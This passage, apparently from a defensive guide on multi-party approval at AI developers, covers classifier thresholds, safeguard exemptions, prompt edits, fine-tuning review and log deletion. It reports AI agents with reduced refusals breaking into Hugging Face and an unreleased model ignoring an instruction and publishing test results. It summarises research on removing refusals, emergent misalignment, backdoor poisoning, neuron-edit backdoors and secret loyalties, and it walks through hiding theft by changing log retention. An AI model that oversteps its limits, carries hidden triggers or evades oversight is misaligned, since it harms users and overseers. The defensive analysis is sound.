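| Requests blocked | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 190,500 | 42,000 |
| Dangerous requests blocked | 9,500 | 8,000 |
| **Dangerous requests that pass** | **500** | **2,000** |

The change would raise the share of traffic that passes from 99.80% to 99.95%. It would let through four times as many dangerous requests, but it would also stop blocking 148,500 legitimate requests a day. The approver has to weigh these two effects, and will probably think the change trivial if the request form gives only the two percentages.

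A real developer doesn't know how many of its requests are dangerous, so the approver needs to read a sample of the requests that the change would let through. In this example, 150,000 more requests pass each day and 1% of them are dangerous. A random sample of 100 would contain no dangerous requests about 37% of the time, and a sample of 500 less than 1% of the time. Reading 500 requests takes hours, but a separate model can rank them first so that the approver reads only the most worrying ones.

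During an hour's wait for the approver, the old threshold would block about 6,200 legitimate requests and about 60 dangerous ones that the new threshold would have allowed. That wait is easy to justify for a classifier that detects requests for help with biological weapons. If the classifier only blocks swearing, the developer could let one person change the threshold, then review the change later.

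### Replacing a classifier

A new classifier rarely blocks everything the old one did. It may catch twice as many dangerous requests overall and still miss a few that the old one caught, so by the test above, replacing a classifier is nearly always partly safeguard-reducing.

An engineer can avoid waiting for approval to replace a classifier by running the new one alongside the old one. If the system blocks any request that either classifier flags, it still blocks everything it did before, so she can add the new one without a second person's approval. Running both uses more computing power and blocks more legitimate users, which gives her a good reason to seek approval to retire the old one. By then, the approver can compare how the two have performed on the same traffic.

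This arrangement is useful when someone discovers a new jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards. Anthropic aims to strengthen its classifiers against a new jailbreak within days or weeks, depending on the threat. One method is to generate many variations of the attack with a model and train a classifier on them. An approval that takes an hour adds little to the days spent building a fix, but there is no reason to delay a finished fix even by an hour.

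### Exempting a customer or an internal team

A vaccine researcher may need answers that a biology classifier would block. Anthropic exempts some organisations from certain classifier actions after checking that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed the usage policy. It then monitors how they use the exemption and can turn the classifiers back on if it suspects misuse. In describing the system, Anthropic doesn't say how many employees must approve an exemption.

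An exemption affects far fewer users than a new threshold, but for those users it can remove the protection completely. An approver can judge an exemption request fairly easily because it names an organisation, a purpose and a set of accounts. The approver should not work in sales or depend on the customer's business. They should check that the exemption covers only the topics the customer needs and only named accounts, so that one stolen password doesn't give a thief the whole organisation's permissions.

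Every exemption should also have an end date. Ending an exemption tightens restrictions, so software can do it on that date without approval, but renewing one should again require two people to approve it. If a developer handled 300 grants and renewals a year, and each took 30 minutes of approvers' time, the total would be 150 hours, less than a tenth of one employee's working year.

Internal teams need the same rule. Engineers who study wrongly blocked requests may ask to bypass the classifier for a week and still have the exemption a year later, when half of them work on something else. They often don't need the exemption, because running the classifier on a copy of the traffic lets them see its scores without any user getting an unfiltered answer.

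### Switching safeguards off for a test

Evaluators often have a good reason to remove safeguards. If a model refuses to answer questions about a dangerous virus, they can't tell whether it could answer them. This matters because someone who stole the weights could train the refusals away. But a capable model without safeguards can do harm during the test. In OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation, for example, agents running with reduced refusals broke into Hugging Face.

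The approver should therefore check whether customers could reach the altered model, what tools it has, whether it can access the internet, and when the safeguards will come back on. Turning safeguards off on a test copy with its own address is much safer than doing so on the live system, because an engineer who forgets to turn them back on there leaves every customer's conversations unprotected.

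Developers should be able to turn off a classifier's blocking without turning off its monitoring. Evaluators testing what a model can do need the classifier to stop blocking answers, but it can still score them and alert someone. Many tests that supposedly require "safeguards off" could run this way. A request to turn off the alerts as well should need its own explanation, and the approver should usually refuse it if the model can use tools.

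Some tests don't require the most dangerous model. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic invited outside researchers to attack its new classifiers as applied to an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. A successful attack showed a weakness in the classifiers without giving the attacker answers from the more capable model. Testing on an older model doesn't work for measuring what the new model knows.

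As with safety cases for training jobs, one approval can cover a series of tests, provided that software stops any test that uses an unapproved model or tool or runs after the approved end date.

### A tightening that blocks legitimate users

Suppose an engineer means to lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.45 but types 0.05, and the classifier blocks 5% of all requests. In the earlier example, that is 5 million requests a day, or about 208,000 an hour instead of the usual 8,300. Some of those users may need an answer right away, such as a nurse asking about an overdose.

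This is a serious objection to letting one person tighten safeguards, but requiring approval is a burdensome way to address it. Software can apply the new threshold to 1% of traffic for five minutes and stop the rollout if the number of blocked requests more than doubles. The typing error would then block about 170 requests before the software detected it. An engineer responding to an attack can skip the trial, but doing so alerts a colleague.

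Undoing a tightening is harder to classify because it restores an approved version, which one person may do, but also lets more through, which requires two. If one person could always restore an approved version, someone could undo a change that a colleague had made an hour earlier to stop an attack. The developer can let the engineer who made a tightening undo it alone within, say, an hour, unless someone has marked it as a response to an incident. Otherwise, removing it should count as a loosening. A malicious engineer gains nothing from tightening a threshold and then undoing it, because that only restores the setting the company had already approved.

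The July failure at xAI shows why "approved version" needs a careful definition. Old instructions came back, and an engineer might have described restoring them as a return to a known version. But instructions that were harmless with last year's model may not be safe after the model changes. One person acting alone should therefore be able to restore only a complete configuration whose parts recently ran together, including the prompt, the surrounding code, the model and the classifiers.

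### Prompt edits whose direction is unclear

The February edit to Grok made the model less honest about two powerful people by restricting which sources it could use. Few users would call that a safeguard, but the employee could have described the edit as a tightening, and a program that counted prohibitions would have classified it as one.

Other edits look like matters of style. After the July incident, xAI experimentally removed instructions to find which ones had caused the problem. It concluded that instructions to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging" and to understand a post's tone and reflect it had led Grok to echo extremist posts. The GPT-4o prompt contained a similar instruction about tone. An approver who read either prompt might easily have seen nothing wrong.

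A second person should therefore approve any new wording, whatever effect its author expects it to have. The approver should see both the text and the results of automatic tests, including how the model answers a few hundred difficult questions before and after the edit. The tests won't catch everything. OpenAI's launch checks in April 2025 didn't include a test for flattery, and the company added one only after the reversal.

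In an emergency, an engineer should be able to restore the last approved configuration or switch the feature off without waiting for approval. The developer can also prepare a few emergency instructions in advance, such as one that tells the model to decline a whole topic, and let any engineer on duty add them. Any other change should need approval from the colleague on call. A general exception for urgent edits at night would be dangerous, because someone could have used it to make the 3:15 a.m. change in May.

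Approval for prompt edits has a modest cost of $125,000 a year if a developer makes 2,500 edits and each approval costs $50. xAI admitted to two unauthorised edits in three months, so the yearly number of attempts is easier to estimate for prompt edits than for weight theft. If there are two attempts a year and approval stops half of them, the rule pays for itself when an average incident costs more than $125,000. But xAI is an unusual case, and for a developer that expects one attempt in ten years, an average incident would have to cost more than $2.5 million. That is plausible for a product with hundreds of millions of users but not for a small internal tool.

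### Small loosenings that add up

Engineers who adjust thresholds every week will ask for permission to make small changes alone. Suppose the developer lets them raise a threshold by up to 0.03 without approval. Ten increases of 0.03 take it from 0.5 to 0.8, and the number of dangerous requests that pass each day rises from 500 to 2,000, without a second person reviewing any of the changes. This can happen without anyone planning it, since each engineer may just be responding to that week's complaints.

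The system should compare each new setting with the last approved one instead of with last week's. With a limit of 0.03 above the approved threshold, the first small step takes effect without approval and the second needs it. This is the same remedy as the cumulative computing budget for training runs.

Like threshold changes, exemptions, prompt edits and new classifiers can each weaken the protection slightly. A developer can measure their combined effect by regularly sending 10,000 dangerous test requests through the whole system, using each kind of account. Suppose 500 got through at the time of the last approval. If each test draws a fresh sample, chance typically moves that number by about 22, so a rise of 100 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The developer could then stop all further loosening until two people have reviewed the changes as a whole.

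Approving each change separately isn't enough, because each request may look reasonable on its own. OpenAI said that several changes in the GPT-4o update had looked beneficial individually but may have combined to make the model flatter users. Approvers should see how the system performs with all the changes made since the last full review, not only the one they are reviewing.

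## Fine-tuning models that are in use

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in the same ways as a new system prompt, but it stores the change in the weights, where nobody can read it. Each training example usually pairs a request with an answer, and training makes the model more likely to give similar answers. Models also learn to refuse dangerous requests from examples, so a few new examples can undo that training.

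Fine-tuning can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase or date. It can also make the model slightly favour a person or company in every answer, which users may never notice.

### Losing refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers train through an online interface. They tested it on 330 requests that AI developers' usage policies prohibit and had GPT-4 grade the answers. The table gives the share of answers with the worst grade. The starting rates differ because the tests used different system prompts.

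| Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ten openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Ten harmless-looking examples that teach obedience | 0% | 87.3% |
| Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Examples that plant a backdoor, tested without the trigger | 1.8% | 4.2% |
| The same backdoor, tested with the trigger | Not given | 63.3% |

The first of these jobs cost less than $0.20. GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. Qi and colleagues had customer access, which only let them upload data and choose how many times the model trained on it. An employee with permission to fine-tune may control every setting and avoid the screening of uploaded data, so she could do at least as much damage to the same model.

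The Alpaca result suggests that an engineer who fine-tunes a model to follow instructions better may unintentionally weaken its refusals, even if her data contains no harmful examples.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, researchers found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI with 6,000 examples of bad advice in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice included robbing a bank among its suggestions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model.

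A developer is unlikely to train on 6,000 pieces of bad advice by accident. Wang and colleagues also tested a more realistic failure, in which a model learned to cheat on real coding tasks. The model became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though not broadly malicious. An approver who checked only for openly malicious answers would have missed these changes.

Later work suggests that the format of the data and the method of training both matter. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that human-written documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause the effect, while synthetic requests and answers based on the same content did. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that the effect was strong in a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers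 that make up its weights) but almost absent in two smaller ones. It also depended on how much of the model the training could change. A harmless result on a small model is therefore poor evidence that the same data is safe for a large one.

This research matters less for insider threats than the work on backdoors does, because a saboteur is unlikely to choose a method that makes the model give obviously harmful advice, such as recommending bank robbery, which the first tester would notice. It matters more for careless data work, where the damage is easy to repair once someone notices it. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code.

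### Backdoors

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model write gibberish when the prompt contained a trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and behave normally when it was not. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success.

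An insider, or a contractor who supplies fine-tuning data, therefore needs to add only a small number of examples, however large the dataset is. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that normally follows, but found that more training on clean data weakened some of them. Later training offers less protection when the model is already in use, because a saboteur can put the examples into the last job before promotion.

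In 2026, the security firm ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Help Net Security reported that when the altered model ran as a coding agent and met its trigger, it handed over a project's passwords or keys. The trigger can be a customer's name or "a date that hasn't come yet", according to ProjectDiscovery's account, quoted in Schneier (2026), *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, used only ten poisoned examples to make an open-weight model write code that attackers could exploit, in about an hour and for less than $100.

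These outsiders altered models that anyone can download, and the danger they demonstrated is to people who download a tampered copy. An insider at a developer has the same access to the weights, at least if her job includes fine-tuning. But she still has to get her version into use, which the outsiders did not try to do at any developer.

Microsoft researchers have shown that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a model without training it. They did so by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, small components that in this case were rarely active. A change of date during a routine task could then make an agent download and run the attacker's code. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), Microsoft has not seen anyone use the method in a real attack, but warns that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage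 system could expose a developer's own models. A rule that required approval for every fine-tuning job would miss this attack because it involves no fine-tuning.

### Why approval should come at promotion

If a developer has 400 researchers who each start five fine-tuning jobs a week, they will start 100,000 jobs in a 50-week year. At $50 per approval, approving them all would cost $5 million. If 150 of the resulting checkpoints go into use, only about one request in 670 would produce a model that could affect anyone outside the research team. Approvers would also read each request too early, before there is a trained model to test.

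Promotion happens about three times a week in this example, after the tests have finished, so the developer can spend ten hours of staff time on each review. At $200 an hour, that costs about $300,000 a year. If honest mistakes produce one harmful checkpoint a year that automatic tests miss, and reviewers catch 30% of them, the rule pays for itself when an average mistake costs more than $1 million, which is plausible for a product with millions of users.

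Even if checkpoints are reviewed at promotion, an unpromoted one can do harm while researchers work with it. Developers have to address this risk by containing and monitoring research jobs, as they must for large training runs.

Published controls deal more with theft than with promoting checkpoints to live use. For putting models into use, RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting weights, storing them on secure servers and restricting access by role. Its controls for weights at that stage don't include a second person's approval before new weights go live. Restricting access helps against outsiders, but the person who promotes checkpoints needs access.

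### What counts as a promotion

A developer should define promotion by its effect, as with exports. A promotion is any change after which staff outside the project, customers or other company systems get answers from different weights. This includes changes that leave the main model file untouched. Many fine-tuning methods produce an adapter, a small file of extra weights that a server loads beside the main model. Swapping an adapter changes the model's behaviour, but a system that checks only the main file would not detect the swap.

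Merging two models or compressing one also counts as fine-tuning. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that both can weaken a model's protections without affecting how well it performs its tasks. The definition of models in use should include those that customers never see but that grade other models, write their training data or review code, because an altered grader can affect every model trained with it.

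Internal releases need the same approval. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and posted them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI withdrew the model, and a safety researcher there later said that the company had improved its safeguards and redeployed it, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Returning such a model to staff is a promotion even though no customer will use it, but a researcher loading her own checkpoint to see how it performs is not.

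In an emergency, one engineer can still restore the last approved configuration or tighten a classifier alone, as with prompt changes.

### What the approver should see

The approver first needs to know where the data came from. The request should list every file, who supplied it, who last changed it and, for synthetic data, which model wrote it. Software can compare this list with the one for the last approved version, so that the approver can concentrate on what is new. If only a few harmful examples have been planted, a random sample will probably miss them, as with large training runs. A model can read every example, but it may not recognise all the harmful ones. In the experiments by Qi and colleagues, GPT-4 gave the highest harm score to all 100 openly harmful examples and flagged none of the ten that taught obedience.

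The approver should also see how the new weights differ from the last approved version. Microsoft advises comparing every checkpoint with the model it is supposed to come from, before deployment and after each update. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, whereas a direct edit tends to make large changes in a few places. But poisoned training data can produce the same broad changes as clean data, so this comparison is better at detecting tampering with the weights file than at detecting a bad dataset.

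Comparing the two versions' internal activity as they answer the same questions can help detect bad data. Wang and colleagues used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into about two million features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. One feature, which they linked to a "toxic persona", was more active in every misaligned model they examined. They could sometimes use it to detect that a training procedure would cause misalignment before their tests of the model's answers did. An unexplained rise in such a feature's activity is a good reason for an approver to ask questions, even if they don't understand the method.

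Test results should come from a system that the requester doesn't control, and they should include the previous version's scores. Even then, they can falsely reassure an approver. In the 2023 experiments, the backdoored model gave the worst kind of answer to about 14 of the 330 prohibited requests, up from about 6 before training. An approver might well have taken the increase for a side effect of ordinary training, since the model trained on Alpaca gave that kind of answer to about 105 of them.

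Finally, the approver needs a record that links the promoted file to the reviewed job. Without one, an engineer could have one checkpoint reviewed and promote another, or edit a few neurons after the tests. As Microsoft and NVIDIA write in a joint paper, "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." The training system should record the fingerprints of the starting model, the data, the code and the finished checkpoint. The testing system then adds its results for the finished checkpoint's fingerprint. After the approver agrees, the approval system signs that fingerprint, and servers reject unsigned weights just as they reject unsigned prompts.

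Before putting the most important fine-tuned models into use, the developer could have someone outside the team repeat the fine-tuning job from the recorded data and compare the results. Small numerical differences are normal, but a few large ones would suggest that someone had edited the original model's weights. Short jobs take little enough compute to repeat. Repeating the job would not expose poisoned data, because the second model would learn the same backdoor.

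### What the review cannot detect

Nobody can test every possible backdoor trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and trying them all at a million per second would take about four years. A trigger can also be something other than a phrase. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how a researcher planted the same backdoor in five open models with one small fine-tuning job each. The trigger was a concept that the model had to infer from many small cues, so there was no suspicious word to search for.

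Scanners can help detect backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a scanner for open-weight models. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned data, so the scanner extracts what a model has memorised and looks for text that affects the model in unusual ways. According to Хакер's *В Microsoft создали сканер для обнаружения бэкдоров в LLM* (2026), it works best when the trigger produces a predictable output and may miss more complex behaviour. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, has said that no scan can prove beyond doubt that a model is safe.

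Comparing two versions of a model also can't reveal a backdoor that both contain. If someone poisoned the original training, every later version may inherit the backdoor.

The review is therefore much better at catching mistakes and substituted files than at catching a patient saboteur who controls part of the data. In the inequality, d should be set low for a skilled backdoor. The harm such a backdoor can do depends partly on the model's permissions, so Microsoft also recommends isolating the code that agents write, restricting their network traffic and requiring a person's approval for high-impact commands.

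### Customers' fine-tuning

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an interface. The customer uploads examples, the developer runs the training, and only that customer can use the resulting model. If customers submitted 3,000 jobs a day and employees spent five minutes reviewing each, the developer would need about fifty full-time reviewers, who would be reading customers' confidential data all day. Automatic screening therefore has to replace human approval for these jobs.

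Screening the uploaded data is not enough. OpenAI's fine-tuning screening at the time flagged none of the 100 harmful examples that Qi and colleagues uploaded. They told OpenAI before publishing, so the screening may have changed. The developer can also mix its own safety examples into every customer's data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 such examples to the 100 harmful ones, the rate of the worst answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the 1.8% before fine-tuning.

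Testing each finished model before the customer can use it catches many cases that data screening misses, but not backdoors, which Souly and colleagues planted in GPT-3.5 Turbo through the fine-tuning interface. The developer should therefore keep running its safety classifiers on the customer's traffic. A classifier that checks the model's answers can block a dangerous one no matter how the model learned to give it.

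Two people should still approve any change that loosens the screening or exempts a customer from it, as with other classifiers. Offering one customer's version to everybody, or using that customer's data in the developer's own product, is a promotion and needs the full review.

### Internal versions without refusals

Developers keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the usual training to refuse. Researchers use them to test what a model can do. Delaney and colleagues note, for example, that Anthropic used one in a trial of how much Claude Mythos Preview helps people with virology protocols.

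These versions can do harm without being promoted, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. A malicious employee could also ask a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack, which approval at promotion would not prevent. A second person should therefore approve each grant of access, and each grant should name the person, state the purpose and have a time limit. Logging and monitoring should stay on, as in other tests without safeguards.

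Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers report how many people can fine-tune their internal models, and how many can use versions with reduced safety filters. The second number can be misleading on its own. Suppose 30 people have approved access to a helpful-only model, while 400 can fine-tune the normal version and use the result. If fine-tuning on a few examples is enough to remove the refusals, all 400 can make a helpful-only version, and the approval rule covers fewer than a tenth of the people it should.

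Requiring approval for every fine-tuning job would close this gap but interrupt 400 people all year. It is better to make unapproved versions less useful for harm. Any checkpoint fine-tuned from a highly capable model should run only in the research environment, with logging and output classifiers that its creator can't turn off. A researcher who needs those controls removed would have to get the same approval as someone who wants the official helpful-only version.

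### Secret loyalties

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) describes a much more serious use of hidden behaviour. Anyone who has tried to seize power has needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems take over their work and obey a small group, that group could seize power without them. Someone with enough control over training might give a model a secret loyalty to themselves. The model would behave normally until it, or copies of it, held important positions in government or the armed forces. Models that help to build their successors could also pass the loyalty on to them.

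The last step is more plausible than it was a few years ago. According to Transformer, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's internal code. Delaney and colleagues list several ways a person or a model could corrupt later models, including poisoned synthetic data and altered graders.

But nobody has publicly demonstrated a loyalty of this kind. The backdoors in the experiments make a model do something fairly specific, such as run a command or answer a forbidden question. A secretly loyal model would have to work out what benefits one person in situations its trainer never foresaw, and hide that it was doing so. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data. Emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can produce a broad disposition, but researchers exposed it in the affected models by asking 44 simple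 questions.

Wide use might also expose such a model, since millions of conversations give it many chances to make a mistake. This objection is weaker if the loyalty stays inactive until the model gets access to, say, a military network, which ordinary users can't provide. Another objection is that many employees work on a leading model and one of them would probably notice. That gives some protection now, but it will give less as models do more of the work.

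Milder versions need much less skill. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to make an older model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. Someone could try the same with the name of a rival company or a politician. An approver can look for this by asking the original and fine-tuned models the same questions about many people and companies, and checking whether the answers have changed for only a few.

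Requiring approval to promote a model makes it harder for one engineer to introduce a secret loyalty, because she has to explain her data to someone else and can't replace the file afterwards. Like approval of prompt changes, it does little to stop a chief executive from introducing one. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing models for secret loyalties. To guard against a company's own leaders, the auditors would need to come from outside the company and have access to the records of earlier versions, since a loyalty may have been introduced long before the version under review.

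## Deleting logs and switching off logging

Auditors can examine how a developer trained an earlier version of a model only if the records still exist. Any check made after an operation also depends on records. If one engineer is allowed to stop a training run alone and a colleague reviews the decision the next day, the colleague needs a log that the engineer cannot change. OpenAI could replay the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face through its new monitoring only because it had a record of what the agents did.

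If people can erase the logs of their own actions, investigators can't tell which files a thief copied or which checkpoints a saboteur altered, and the developer may have to treat all of them as compromised. Employees who expect to leave no trace also have less to fear, so they are more likely to try to misuse any other operation, including those that need no approval.

Audit logs record what staff, programs and AI agents do inside the company's systems, while conversation logs record what users ask a model and how it answers. Investigators may need both, but users often have a right to make the developer delete their conversations, whereas employees usually can't make their employer erase the record of what they did at work.

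### An engineer who changed the log settings

Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer with administrator access to his employer's Amazon cloud servers and code repositories. In December 2020, while interviewing for another job, he downloaded gigabytes of confidential data. According to *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), he altered log retention policies to hide the downloads and renamed session files so that coworkers seemed responsible. He then joined the team repairing the damage and, posing as an anonymous hacker, demanded 50 bitcoin, worth about $1.9 million.

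Sharp had also hidden his internet address behind a commercial privacy service. An internet outage at his home exposed the address during the theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Companies should not rely on such accidents to identify a thief.

In February 2023, he pleaded guilty to intentionally damaging a protected computer, wire fraud and lying to the FBI. Prosecutors had described the altered retention policies as part of the damage. The judge rejected his claim that the theft began as an "unsanctioned security drill", according to Bloomberg Law's *Engineer Gets 6 Years After Saying His Theft Made Ubiquiti Safer* (2023), which identified his employer as Ubiquiti. She sentenced him to six years in prison and ordered him to pay $1,590,487 in restitution.

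An approver would at least have had a reason to ask why the retention period needed to be shortened. The case also shows that the people investigating an incident should not have permission to change the logs, because one of them may have caused it. After the FBI searched his home, Sharp planted news stories claiming that an unknown hacker had taken over the company's cloud accounts, and the company's market value then fell by more than $4 billion. A company can answer such a story more convincingly with records that no employee could have altered.

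### Operations with the same effect as deletion

Sharp's method was to change a setting, and several other operations can destroy evidence without a delete command.

| Operation | What investigators lose | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Shortening the retention period | Old records at once, new ones soon after | A second person |
| Stopping collection | Everything from then on | A second person, and an alarm when a source goes silent |
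| Narrowing what the log records | Details such as a file's destination | A second person |
| Altering entries | The true name, time or command | No permission for anyone; corrections go in as new entries |
| Destroying the key to encrypted logs | Every entry that needs the key | A second person, and a spare key with another team |
| Flooding a log that has a fixed size | The oldest entries | An alarm for unusual volume |
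| Moving logs to storage that nobody can search quickly | Time, and sometimes the whole investigation | A second person if retrieval would take days |

Narrowing a log is easy to justify because logs are bulky. Suppose an engineer proposes recording a random 1% of file transfers instead of all of them. A theft completed in one transfer would have a 1% chance of being recorded, and a thief who needed 56 separate transfers to copy a model would have about a 57% chance of leaving no entry. The approver should ask which operations on the approval list would lose entries, and keep full records of those.

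The parties in a copyright case against OpenAI dispute the effect of moving logs. News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of publishers that includes The New York Times, allege that the company made tens of billions of ChatGPT conversations unsearchable by compressing them. Compression is a normal way to save money, and an engineer who compresses old logs may never think of it as removing evidence.

Records are sometimes deleted by accident. In 2024, the New York Times accused OpenAI of destroying data on a machine that the newspaper's lawyers were using to inspect training data. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the Times had requested a change to the machine's setup, and the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive where its team had stored searches. OpenAI says no actual data was lost and the Times only had to repeat the searches. On this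 account, both sides had agreed to the change without noticing what it would erase. Software should therefore work out which records a change would remove and list them on the request form.

Staff may have a good reason to hide part of an entry, for example when a program has logged a customer's password. They should hide it in the copy that people read and lock the original away. In December 2025, OpenAI gave the publishers 20 million conversations with more than 19 billion redactions, and the judge called the result unusable, according to News Plaintiffs. OpenAI could supply a version with fewer redactions the next month, which would have been impossible if the redaction tool had overwritten its only copy.

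### A retention setting cut from 365 days to 1

Suppose a developer keeps audit logs for 365 days, and a cleanup program deletes older entries every night. At noon on Monday, an engineer changes the retention period to one day. That night, the program deletes every entry more than a day old, which removes 364 of the 365 days of logs. On Tuesday morning, she copies files she has no right to take. On Tuesday night, the program deletes the entry that recorded her change to the retention period, and on Wednesday night it deletes the entries that recorded the theft. On Friday, she sets the retention period back to 365 days.

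She never ran a delete command, and any record of the deletions names the cleanup program instead of her. The only remaining entry about her shows that she lengthened the retention period on Friday, which looks like an improvement.

If a developer requires approval only for the delete command, an engineer can shorten the log retention setting without asking anyone. The rule should instead require a second person to approve any action that would cause a record to be deleted earlier than the last approved policy allows. That wording also covers a series of small reductions to the retention period, or a new cleanup program that reads a different setting.

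Applying a shorter retention period only to new entries would have saved the old 364 days of logs, but not the record of Tuesday's theft, which happened after the change. Delaying the change by two weeks and alerting the security team would have protected both, if somebody had read the alert.

Requiring approval for these changes costs little because they are rare. With 50 requests a year at $100 each, the rule costs $5,000 a year. Suppose that once in twenty years someone tries to hide a serious incident in a way other controls would miss, and that approval stops half of these attempts. The rule then pays for itself if losing the record costs more than $200,000. Sharp's restitution was almost eight times that, although it covered the whole crime.

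### Unerasable storage and separate copies

A developer can also keep logs where nobody can erase them before a set date, or send copies to a team whose storage the engineers can't access.

| Control | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | One person deleting records or changing log settings | Collusion, or an approver who doesn't read the request | Waiting |
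| Unerasable storage | Anyone deleting or altering stored entries early | Entries that never reach the storage | Mistakes stay until the date too |
| Copies with a separate team | An engineer destroying the only copy | That team's own administrators | A second bill, and another place to steal from |

Unerasable storage protects the records already in it better than multi-party approval does, because even two dishonest employees working together can't delete them. Requiring approval to delete those records therefore adds nothing. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, offers "immutability", which prevents anyone from altering or deleting backup data before its retention period ends. However, an administrator acting alone can remove that protection unless the company has locked it, according to Microsoft's *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup*.

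Locking a retention period is itself irreversible. An engineer who types 3,650 days instead of 365 commits the company to storing the data for ten years. If a developer produces one terabyte of audit logs a day and storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, storing one year's logs costs about $88,000 a year, and storing ten years' logs would eventually cost about $880,000 a year. A second person should check the period before anyone locks it.

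If a separate team holds a copy of the logs, engineers can clear a full disk at any hour without asking anyone. The separate team can also compare the two copies to find altered entries. But its members could delete their own copy, so they need either storage that can't be erased or someone outside the team to approve deletions. The second copy roughly doubles the storage bill and adds staff costs.

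Neither arrangement helps with log entries that were never written. For operations on the approval list, the developer can configure the system to act only after the log storage confirms that it has the entry. A thief who switched off logging would then be unable to export weights. A fault in the log storage would also stop every legitimate export, which is tolerable for a few hundred operations a year but not for every command. For everything else, each server can send a short signal every minute, and the separate team can investigate when the signals stop.

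A faulty logging program sometimes takes down the service it records. One engineer should be able to pause the program for an hour, in keeping with NIST's exception for immediate responses. The pause should alert the separate team, and logging should restart automatically. Keeping it off for longer should require a second person's approval.

### How Azure puts a second person over backup deletion

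Azure offers multi-party approval for backups. Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* describes a vault that holds the backups and a separate object, called a Resource Guard, that controls dangerous operations on the vault. One administrator manages the vault and another owns the guard.

To delete a backup, the vault's administrator asks the guard's owner for a temporary role and starts the deletion once the owner grants it. Azure checks for the role before deleting the backup, and the operation fails without it. The owner must make sure that the role ends afterwards, and a separate Microsoft tool can end it automatically after a set time.

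This is closer to approving access than to approving a single act, because Microsoft describes the role as covering the protected operations in general. The guard's owner should therefore grant the role for minutes rather than days, and check afterwards what the requester did with it.

A guard always covers disabling "soft delete" (a period in which staff can recover deleted backups) and removing the guard itself. Other operations it can cover include deleting backup data, shortening retention and disabling immutability, but a company can exclude these. The company could then truthfully say that it uses multi-party approval for backups while one person can still delete them. Exclusions apply to every vault connected to the guard, so one careless choice can affect many vaults.

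Microsoft says soft delete keeps deleted data recoverable for 14 to 180 days, and a company can turn it on permanently. Fourteen days would help after a mistake but perhaps not after a theft, since prosecutors say Linwei Ding uploaded files from Google for about a year.

The protection also fails if the vault's administrator holds a powerful role on the guard, because she can then approve her own requests. Microsoft says isolation is greatest when the guard is in a separate tenant, meaning a separate directory of users and permissions, but that arrangement is harder to test. The guard protects only the backups in the vault, not the original data, so an AI developer that used it for audit logs would still have to protect the live logs by other means or treat the backup as the authoritative copy.

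### When a developer has to delete

Privacy laws and customer contracts can require a developer to delete records that an investigator might want. *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025) describes OpenAI's usual practice. When a consumer deletes a chat, OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it must keep the chat for legal or security reasons. It deletes business customers' API inputs and outputs after 30 days, and never stores them for customers with a Zero Data Retention arrangement.

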